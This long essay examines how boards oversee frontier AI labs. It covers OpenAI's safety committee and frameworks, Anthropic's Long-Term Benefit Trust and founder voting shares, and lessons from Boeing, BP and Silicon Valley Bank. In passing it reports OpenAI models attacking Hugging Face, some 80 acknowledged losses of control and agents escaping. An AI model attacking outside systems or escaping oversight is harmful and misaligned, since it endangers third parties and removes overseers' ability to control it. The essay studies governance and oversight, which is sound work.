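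The launch was hard to judge because OpenAI had not finished its rules for such a model. The Preparedness Framework describes no safeguards for models at the Critical level because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, the company restarted its largest training run on 28 August and classed Astra as Critical on 1 September without having updated the framework. OpenAI did put protections in place, including isolated test environments, tighter network access and extra monitoring. The coalition objects that the company improvised them when it should have applied standards set in advance.

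OpenAI had announced in August that it would adopt new safeguards, update the framework and slow its training in the meantime, which is better than carrying on as before. But if the committee approved Astra, it did so without a published standard that others could use to check its decision. Directors would also have had no such standard to cite as grounds for refusal or to show that the safeguards were sufficient.

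OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later in September, reportedly because of its own researchers' concerns. The committee may have rejected the model, supported managers who had already decided to drop it, or heard about the decision afterwards.

### Two frameworks with different legal force

The Preparedness Framework remains in effect alongside the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one and identifies four main differences.

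| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models that reach the Critical level | Further development stops | No matching commitment |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI works with them to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging dangers and safeguards | Does not assign it that responsibility |
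| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53, under which a developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state can therefore most easily enforce the promises in that document, which are weaker than those OpenAI has made elsewhere. Companies often promise less in a document that carries penalties, so the difference alone does not show that OpenAI intends to break its stronger promises. But it leaves the committee as one of the few bodies that can hold OpenAI to them.

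The Preparedness Framework gives the committee little help in acting as a check. OpenAI said it would review the framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not updated it for 17 months. The text predates the restructuring, so it does not mention that OpenAI now consists of a nonprofit and a company, or that the committee can require safeguards and halt a release. The committee has those powers under the agreements regardless, but an employee who consulted the framework to find out who could stop a dangerous model would not learn the full answer.

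### Part-time members without a known staff

The committee's part-time members still have no publicly known staff of their own. Not For Private Gain reports that the Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September.

The committee's workload could be heavy. Spending two hours on each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI has acknowledged would take a member about 160 hours, or four working weeks, not counting time spent reading about new models.

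The agreements require the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, at no charge. The terms of that support are not public, so the committee may be getting more help than outsiders can see. But employees on loan from the company would have to return to the managers whose decisions they had been checking. It would be safer for the committee to have its own permanent staff, and the Foundation can afford them. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, and ten experts costing $1 million each would take up at most 1% of that.

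Taylor, who chairs both boards, may not see overseeing safety as the Foundation's job. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial he called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that does AI research and "ensures safety". He had been asked whether the Foundation had staff for safety research, so he may not have been thinking of the committee. But Not For Private Gain is right that the agreements make the Foundation responsible for overseeing safety as well as giving money away.

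### Directors with business ties

OpenAI added two directors to both its boards on 21 July 2026, the day it announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The new directors are David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. Both banks are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects their appointment with a possible stock market listing in 2027.

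According to Not For Private Gain, six of the Foundation's ten directors at that point had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Besides Vélez and Vince, they were Altman, who has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers; Taylor, whose company Sierra builds chatbots on OpenAI's models; D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major customer; and Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion data-centre fund. A customer may want new models quickly and on good terms, but it also has reason to fear an unsafe one. OpenAI can still meet the requirement for a majority of independent directors, because the company's board decides for itself whether a tie compromises a director's independence.

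The committee looks better than the board as a whole. Of the four members OpenAI named in September 2024, only D'Angelo is on the coalition's list. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard critics published for the agreements' first anniversary, adds that he owns equity in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements. But D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, when Quora was already his company, so his business interests don't reliably predict how he votes.

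### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026, days after Astra's launch. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. About six weeks before the one-year deadline, his appointment met the requirement for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", because most directors still sit on both boards.

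He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. As worded, the recusal covers only his government work, so he can still examine OpenAI's models for the committee. The government loses his help evaluating any lab's models.

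Christiano is unlikely to underestimate the danger. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He presented these figures as rough personal beliefs. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In the complaint against OpenAI, the California Attorney General quotes a sentence from the statement and attributes it to the company's "current and former employees".

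OpenAI's willingness to appoint someone with Christiano's doubts is a good sign. The Foundation said people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions made its governance stronger. Christiano thinks other members of the committee also take the risks seriously. But he has only one vote, and if the four members named in 2024 are all still there, three of the five members also sit on the company's board. He and Kolter would need one of those three to win a vote.

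Christiano said AI developers should be judged by "externally verifiable behavior and results". So far the committee has given outsiders very little they can verify.

### The first annual report

OpenAI's for-profit company has to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain had found no report by early September, and none seems to have attracted press coverage since. OpenAI may still have met the deadline with a report that got little notice.

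The coalition has asked that the report explain what counts as a safety and security decision, what staff and money the committee has, when it has used its powers and how it heard about the incidents before the attack. OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold technical details that would help attackers, and Bonta's lawsuit gives it reason to be careful about what it says. The company could still publish the dates of the committee's two requests for delay, the models they concerned and the day the committee's members first heard that agents had escaped.

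## Does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust make its board more independent?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors and can remove them. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and do not sit on its board, whereas most of the people who can remove OpenAI's directors are OpenAI directors themselves. The directors the Trust elects don't depend on investors for their seats. It is harder to say how independent they are of Anthropic's founders, because the founders run the company and gained a good deal of voting power when it listed in November 2026.

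### How the trust works

The trust holds a single share of a special class of stock, Class T. The share pays nothing and the trustees cannot sell it, so its main use is to choose directors. The trust is legally a "purpose trust", which trustees run for a stated purpose rather than for named beneficiaries. Its purpose, which is also the company's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Morley, Berger and Simmerman described the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They had helped draft it as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so their account is more reliable on what the terms are than on whether they are good.

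The trustees' job is to see that Anthropic balances profit against its mission and the interests of the people it affects, which does not require them to put safety above everything else. When Anthropic announced the trust, it said it expected the trustees to leave ordinary business alone and focus on larger questions, such as whether the company's leaders have an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risk rather than race to launch first.

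Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. One of them was Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Under the trust's rules, the serving trustees choose new ones for one-year terms. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about each appointment, but management cannot veto their choice. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, who called this reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

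The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It can only choose directors who might do so.

### How long did the majority take?

Anthropic gave the trust its powers in stages because it wanted time to correct an experimental design and thought young companies often work best with fewer people to consult. Under the 2023 plan, the trustees would choose one of the company's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trustees would elect a majority within four years.

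The last stage may have come well before that deadline. Longterm Wiki dates it to November 2024, citing an earlier version of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, but the site is machine-compiled, so the date needs checking. If the date is correct, the trust had the power to elect a majority of the board for about 17 months before using it.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. There were seven directors, so the trust must have chosen four. Three were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the technology executive Jay Kreps, but the announcement did not identify the fourth. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes by elimination that it was Chris Liddell, a former Trump White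 House official who had joined in February. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, thinks Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president. If so, the majority would have included an executive whom the board oversees.

The trust's majority lasted 38 days, whoever the fourth director was. Kingston dates Narasimhan's appointment to 14 April and Kreps's resignation to 22 May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Loops presumes that Kreps had a conflict of interest. The trust had still not replaced him on 7 October. Anthropic's chief executive breaks ties on the board if he is a director and has no conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei would have decided an even split between the two groups.

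The trust was also short of trustees. Kingston counted three in 2026: the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health; Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy specialist; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic (2026) had announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining, but he is not on Kingston's list. If the trustees decide by simple majority, two of them could have chosen a director.

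The trustees were responsible for filling the seat, and while it stayed empty they gave up the majority that was supposed to be their main source of influence. Suitable candidates are probably hard to find, because directors of an AI company need to be free of business conflicts. None of this shows that managers obstructed the trust.

### What changed when Anthropic listed?

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes "a novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of stock. The final prospectus followed on 19 November, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Stokel-Walker's article of the same day describes the same division of power between the founders and the trust.

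Public investors hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class N shares normally carry no votes and belong mainly to business partners, including the suppliers that bought in at the listing. The trust holds the Class T share. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which let them vote on a few matters but give them no claim on profits. Founder LLC, which the seven co-founders set up, holds the only share in the last class, F. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters.

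Each founder who stays has one vote on how to use that share, and the majority decides, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four people can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote, although all seven founders' Class A shares, including some stock options, came to only about 9% of the company's value at the offer price. Those shares also vote as part of the remaining 49.9%, so the founders have somewhat more than 50.1% if they agree. The arrangement gave Anthropic's leaders extra voting power for the first time, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* noted when the plan emerged.

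The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, according to a Reuters report carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL. Anthropic has used the exemptions that come with this status to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, which vets candidates for the board. The trust was intended to make the board more independent, but it has also allowed a company executive to help decide who joins the board.

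The usual account is that the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, but HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that it elects only three outright and shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. This detail needs some caution because HeadTopics is an aggregator that rewrites other outlets' reports. It is compatible, though, with Anthropic's own statement that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board.

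| Position | Who chooses | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | Serving trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Serving trustees can decline to renew a one-year term |
| Three directors | The trust | The trust |
| Seventh director | The trust, with the nominating committee's consent (HeadTopics) | The trust, with the same consent |
| Three other directors | Shareholders, with 50.1% of the vote held by Founder LLC | Presumably the same shareholders |
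| Chief executive | The board | The board |

If HeadTopics is right, the trust and the founders each control three seats and must agree on who fills the tie-breaking seat, which would stay empty if they disagreed. The chief executive had the casting vote before the listing, and if he still has it, an empty seat would favor management over the trust. The founders could keep the seat empty by delaying agreement, without openly rejecting anyone.

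Anthropic's board has also set up a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither works for Anthropic, and Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows an industry in which companies must finish testing a product before they sell it. But he also runs Novartis, and neither man is an AI researcher. KSL's report does not mention any power to stop a release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement in the prospectus to leave such decisions to the board. OpenAI's committee has stronger formal powers, since it can halt a launch.

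The balance between trust and founders will shift again if most of the founders leave and the Class F share disappears. The board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, with only about a third of the directors up for election each year. Companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win at least two elections to replace most of the board. It would protect both cautious and careless directors from impatient shareholders.

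### Who could overrule the trust?

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described several ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust could elect a majority of the directors, with the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent, and the supermajority required would rise over time.

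Anthropic did not say at first how large a majority of stockholders it would take to override the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an AI Lab Watch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust on terms the public could not see, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The worry was reasonable for a company that had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported in 2024. If two or three large investors together held enough votes to override the trust, the trustees would have to keep them happy.

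Anthropic replied that the trust is an experiment and that few people get something like this right the first time. The trustees are unelected and choose their own successors, so there would have to be a way to stop them if they became careless or used their powers for their own purposes. Morley and colleagues also disclosed that the company and certain groups of long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. Delaware's law on purpose trusts allows this, and it presumably matters only if the trustees break the trust's own rules, which makes it a narrower route to control than it may sound.

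A figure eventually became public. According to Longterm Wiki, the earlier certificate required either 85% of the voting power, starting a year after the final stage of the phase-in, or a combination that included 75% of the founders' voting common stock. Any group with more than 15% of the votes could have blocked the first route. This high threshold weakens the claim that the trust was powerless against investors.

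The certificate that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 was different. Loops found nothing in it that would let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. Loops inferred that any means of abolishing the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret on 7 October. A "Voting Agreement" was also still secret then. The trust appears to be a party to it, and it could in principle limit whom the trust appoints. Loops thought the share offering might make both documents public. It is unclear whether Anthropic has published either, and commentators on the offering have relied mainly on the prospectus.

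Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The Class E shares appear to make this possible, since their only function is to give staff a vote on limited matters. If he is right, the people who can override the trust are now the founders and employees its directors oversee, not the outside investors, such as Amazon and Google, that early critics feared. Outside investors hold at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they could not assemble a supermajority of it without the founders.

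If Anthropic's directors tried to dismiss Dario Amodei as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Anthropic's staff might be able to side with the founders in a vote. OpenAI's staff had no formal say and had to threaten to leave for Microsoft. During that crisis, investors and clients asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. He may be right, though partly because Anthropic insiders could now reverse such a decision without anyone having to resign.

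The employees' role could also protect the trust. If the founders need employees' votes to abolish it, they cannot do so alone. Many AI researchers want more caution, so some employees might prefer to keep a body that could restrain their managers. The founders may also disagree among themselves, although they have stayed together since they left OpenAI. Sharing the vote among seven people is at least safer than giving it to one, as SpaceX has done with Musk.

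### What do the trustees know, and what have they done?

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. This right is broad, but trustees with other careers have to know what to ask for. Anthropic must also warn them before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. It sends them its Risk Reports too, though usually after the chief executive has decided how to respond to the reports.

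If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model they considered too dangerous, they could not forbid it, but they could request the test results and tell the directors what they thought. If the directors did nothing, the trust could replace the three directors it controls outright with people who might vote to stop the launch. Those three would still need a fourth vote, either from the seventh director or from one elected by shareholders. Finding and appointing new directors would take weeks, and the model could be public by then.

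The trust is therefore badly suited to emergencies, and its main contribution comes earlier, when it chooses directors. So far it has chosen experienced business leaders and, if loops is right about Liddell, a former official. None is known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Kingston writes that the trustees are well equipped to think about foreign policy and economic disruption but less so about losing control of an AI system, although Bernanke has endorsed a book warning of that danger.

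In the trust's defence, directors do not need to be researchers if they have good advice, and the METR staff now working inside Anthropic could provide some. An experienced executive may also be better at standing up to a chief executive than a scientist who has never sat on a board. The inexperience of OpenAI's directors contributed to their failure in 2023. But if nobody on the board can evaluate a safety argument, it must rely on someone else's judgement, and the most knowledgeable people in Anthropic's boardroom are likely to be the founders.

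Two decisions from 2026 might show whether the trust has restrained management. One was the limited release of Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. The trustees may have encouraged this, but management also chose it, so it doesn't show what happens when trustees and management disagree.

The other was the February rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take its place, leaving the world no safer.

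The old pledge, however, helped a board by settling the question of a pause before anyone knew how much money it would cost. A director who wanted to stop could point to a rule that the company had already accepted, and managers would have had to explain why they wanted to break it. Without the rule, the director has to make the case for stopping, and in a close race someone can nearly always argue that Anthropic's lead is too small.

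If Anthropic followed its current procedure for changing the policy, the directors voted for the rewrite and the trustees had a chance to object. Neither the board nor the trust seems to have published its reasons. The directors appointed by the trust were not yet a majority, which Anthropic claimed only in April. They could not have blocked the change without other directors' votes, though nothing suggests that they wanted to block it.

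The trust has one direct say in safety decisions, because it must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose a danger. Anthropic may need that argument more often now that it has dropped its pledge to pause development even if rivals don't. If the trustees refused to approve such a report, it would be the clearest evidence yet that they are willing to oppose management.

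There is no public case of the trustees objecting to a company decision, although they may have objected in private and won. The vacant board seat is the best available clue to how readily they use their powers, and it suggests some reluctance.

### Do mission guardians do more harm than good?

Some critics think bodies like the trust could be worse than useless. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a 2026 paper by Idan Reiter and Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who said OpenAI's directors had defeated their own purpose in 2023, develops this idea. Gioino reports that Reiter and Fried focus on "guardians", people who can override a company's investors for the sake of a mission, and that they count only three companies that have ever had them: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

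When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For two decades any disputes stayed private. In 2021 the directors announced they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months, a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion.

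The directors did not get what they wanted either. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later separated its ice cream business from the rest of the company so that the guardians could no longer cost it money. Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians hurt both investors and the mission, and they see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman.

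The harm to investors is less certain than the figures suggest. The pension funds' sales came to about 4% or 5% of the value Unilever lost, and a company that large can lose a fifth of its value in six months for many other reasons. The loss is also weak evidence against having guardians, because their role is to put a mission ahead of profit in some cases, and investors should expect that to lose them money occasionally. If a trust stopped a dangerous model and the share price fell 8%, most people outside the company would think the trust had done its job.

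The claim that guardians defeat their own mission is more troubling, because it applies even if investors' losses do not matter. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had the legal right to decide, but Unilever could make the decision pointless by giving away the Israeli rights, and Microsoft could do so by offering to hire OpenAI's staff. At Anthropic, the founders and employees could perhaps vote to overrule the trust, or leave and start again elsewhere, as the founders did after OpenAI.

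But the paper has only three cases, and one has never been tested. The two failures are also the only two disputes that became public. Ben & Jerry's directors may have won many smaller arguments in the previous 21 years without outsiders hearing about them. Counting only public disasters leaves out any such successes, so it makes guardians look worse than they are. Gioino's article adds that neither Sutskever nor Murati gave their new companies guardians, but founders have an obvious reason not to want guardians, whether or not guardians work.

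Fried considers Anthropic's version better than OpenAI's, because a supermajority of investors can end the trust and remove the directors it chose. Guardians who know this will push the company in their direction, he told Gioino, but "they can't go too far". He also likes the limits on the trust's reach. It chooses a majority of the board and not all of it, and some decisions need more than a bare majority of directors. (Loops found that earlier certificates required either 61% of directors or the investors' own director to approve certain matters. With seven directors, 61% means five votes, one more than the trust would have had.)

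Fried gave that view in June 2026, before Anthropic published its plans for the founders' share. His argument depends on who holds what he calls the kill switch. If investors hold it, the trustees have to avoid ruining the company but can still oppose the chief executive on safety. If the founders and staff hold it, the trustees have to worry about opposing the chief executive at all.

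## Why did boards miss the dangers at Boeing, BP and Silicon Valley Bank?

Frontier labs have had boards with safety duties for only a few years, so much of the evidence about how such boards fail comes from older industries. Directors at the aircraft maker Boeing, the oil company BP and Silicon Valley Bank had the legal power to stop what was going wrong, and officials later investigated why they did not. Boeing and BP also reformed their oversight after a disaster and then had another serious accident, which provides some evidence about whether the reforms helped.

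### Boeing before and between the 737 MAX crashes

The danger at Boeing was MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed for much the same reason on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles many American company disputes. The court's opinion, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), gives a detailed account of what the board knew. The judge, Morgan Zurn, was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so she took the shareholders' allegations as true. The allegations drew on Boeing's own board papers, but the case settled and they were never tested at trial.

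On this account, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The risks the audit committee handled were mostly financial. Safety was not a regular item at board meetings, and no rule required managers to report on it. An internal management group reviewed safety but had no reporting line to the directors. Directors could have read everything Boeing sent them without learning that the software relied on a single sensor. According to JD Supra's *Boeing’s Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*, the shareholders also alleged that the board had focused too much on rapid production.

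The lack of reports is a weaker excuse for the board's conduct after the Lion Air crash. The directors knew that a new aircraft had crashed, and about two weeks later the press reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the software. According to the opinion, the board did not hold a call about the crash until late November, and attendance was optional. Managers presented the crash largely as a publicity problem. In February 2019 the directors put off any internal investigation until regulators had finished theirs. The 737 MAX kept flying, and the second crash came the next month.

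Boeing's board could have asked whether the software could do the same thing again, and whether the aircraft should fly until someone knew, without knowing the full cause of the crash. The board had some reason to wait for the official investigators, since its directors were not engineers and the investigators had the flight recorders.

Zurn let the main claim proceed under the duty of oversight, which legally requires directors to set up reporting on central risks and respond to warnings. She found the shareholders had adequately alleged that most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, JD Supra reports. Insurers then paid the $237.5 million settlement to Boeing itself, because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety experience and to appoint an ombudsperson for staff who do safety work on behalf of the regulator.

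### Did Boeing's safety committee work?

Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019. The company then expanded its safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards, and appointed a chief aerospace safety officer in 2021. On paper, these changes filled the gaps the court had described, because specific directors were now responsible for safety and a senior employee had to report on it.

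On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Everyone on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without putting back four bolts, and that nobody had recorded the work. Because this was a manufacturing fault, not a design fault like MCAS, the committee might have improved design checks and still missed it.

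An expert review that was already under way was a better test of the committee than a single accident. Congress had ordered the review of safety at companies like Boeing after the crashes, and the panel had been working since March 2023, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024). Its members read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, used seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. They published their findings through the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, in the *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*.

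The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety. Employees had several ways to report a concern but did not understand which to use or when. Many doubted that Speak Up, a reporting system set up in 2019, would keep them anonymous, so they preferred to tell their own manager. But managers did not consistently enter these reports into the safety system. A manager could also end up investigating a complaint about their own part of the company while deciding the pay and promotion of its employees.

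All this limits what a board committee can learn. If a factory worker tells a supervisor about a missing record and the supervisor doesn't log it, the committee sees the same figures as if nothing had happened.

Boeing did count how many employees had completed safety training, but it did not measure what they had learned. More than 1,000 Boeing employees carry out inspections and approvals on the FAA's behalf, and Boeing had taken several steps to protect their independence. When the panel asked for data on how well those steps worked, Boeing provided none. A director who asked for that data would presumably not have received any either.

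Boeing also had detailed procedures for judging the safety of product decisions but none for identifying which business decisions affected safety. This gap had already harmed the company. Its human factors specialists, who study how pilots use an aircraft's controls, had once set the standard for the industry. They had lost influence through reorganisation, downsizing and the relocation of the headquarters, none of which would have looked like a safety decision to a board approving it. Boeing was still rebuilding the group when the panel visited.

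Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee advised on how executives' pay should reflect safety. In 2022 the annual award came to 116% of its target, and product safety contributed 5 of those 116 points, or about 4% of the award. An executive with a target of $1 million would have received $1.16 million, of which only $50,000 depended on the product safety score.

The panel did not say whether the committee had done its job. The panel's section on the board relies on a document Boeing sent to shareholders, and its task did not include investigating particular accidents. It also saw improvements, including a reorganisation that gave managers fewer chances to retaliate against staff who work on the FAA's behalf. The committee had existed for less than five years, which may be too short to change a company of Boeing's size. Still, the findings suggest that the board had made someone responsible for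 safety without making sure that reliable information reached them.

The panel made 53 recommendations, including that Boeing collect safety feedback from outsiders and pass the results to the committee. In September 2024 the FAA accepted them all and said it was tracking the completion of each one, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

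### BP at Texas City

BP's directors had a safety measure that was improving, but it was the wrong one. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170, according to the Department of Energy (2007). After an urgent recommendation from the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, the board appointed an outside panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state. The panel published its findings in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007).

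The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety is about preventing accidents such as falls and burns, which hurt one worker at a time. Process safety is about keeping flammable or toxic material from exploding or escaping. BP had greatly reduced its personal injury rates and, in the panel's words as quoted by CBS News, had "mistakenly interpreted" this as a sign that its processes were safe too.

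Suppose a refinery cuts minor injuries from 20 a year to 10, but managers also postpone repairs, raising the yearly chance of a major explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Directors see injuries halve even though an explosion has become ten times as likely. They couldn't detect the added danger from a record without explosions either, because even at the higher risk the refinery has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90), compared with about 99% at the lower risk.

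BP's board had a committee that covered safety, and the directors monitored process safety using what managers presented to them. But Baker and his colleagues found a large gap between how well the safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked, and concluded that the board had not made sure that managers ran an effective system. Better information existed. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that accident investigators had concluded that BP knew of safety lapses at Texas City years before the explosion.

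The panel told the board to hire an independent monitor for at least five years. According to Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices*, the monitor would report annually on how far the company had carried out the panel's advice, and the board would publish its own yearly progress report. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which had asked for the panel, also wanted BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety and adopt new measures of safety performance. This advice was sensible because it would give directors a source of information besides management, better safety data and someone who could interpret it.

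### Why did disaster strike BP again in 2010?

On 20 April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. By then BP's board had a safety committee, an outside monitor about three years into the job, and a very public warning from Texas City.

Part of the explanation is that the Baker panel examined only five American refineries, and the monitor it recommended was for process safety at those refineries. The improvements there may have worked, and Deepwater Horizon is little evidence either way. But nobody had to check the offshore business in the same way, although a deep-sea well can also release flammable material under great pressure. The board could have asked for similar monitoring offshore without a second panel's recommendation.

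The official investigations also found causes further from the boardroom. *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission's report on the spill, found that people on the rig misread a pressure test on the evening of the blowout. From the result, they should have realized that the cement at the bottom of the well had not sealed it. The commission traced the disaster to management failures at BP, at Halliburton, which supplied the cement, and at Transocean, which owned the rig. Many of the companies' risky choices saved time and money, and BP had no adequate way of checking that its late changes to the well plan were safe.

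No director could have corrected the reading of a test that evening, but the board could have required, long before, that engineers get an independent review before changing a well plan and stop when a pressure test gives a confusing result. The board would also have had to learn whether staff followed these rules, which is harder when several companies share the work.

BP and its contractor, Transocean, had also repeated the mistake of treating low injury rates as a sign that a major accident was unlikely. Executives from both companies were on the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an accident that kept anyone off work. The record was real, but they could infer almost nothing about the well from it. The Chemical Safety Board later investigated the blowout and again found that the companies had paid more attention to personal injuries than to the danger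 of a major accident.

The evidence doesn't rule out a more sympathetic reading, that three years was too little time to change a company as large as BP and that the board was moving in the right direction. But the board seemed slow to find the expert it needed. Frank "Skip" Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, sat on the Baker panel in 2007 but didn't join BP's board until November 2010, nearly seven months after the blowout.

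### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's danger was easier to measure than BP's. The bank took deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. As a rule of thumb, a bond whose payments arrive on average in six years loses about 6% of its value when rates rise by one percentage point. At that rate, $100 billion of such bonds would lose about $18 billion if rates rose by three points. A bank can wait for the bonds to pay out in full unless its customers want their money sooner. Most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers who became nervous had good reason to withdraw their money quickly. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

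The Federal Reserve (2023), which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, called the bank's failure "a textbook case of mismanagement". Its review found that managers had failed to handle basic risks and that the board had failed to hold them accountable. Managers had not given the full board adequate information. When the bank's models showed too much interest rate risk, managers changed the models' assumptions so that the measured risk fell, but left most of the actual risk in place. A director who saw only the new result would have thought the problem was shrinking.

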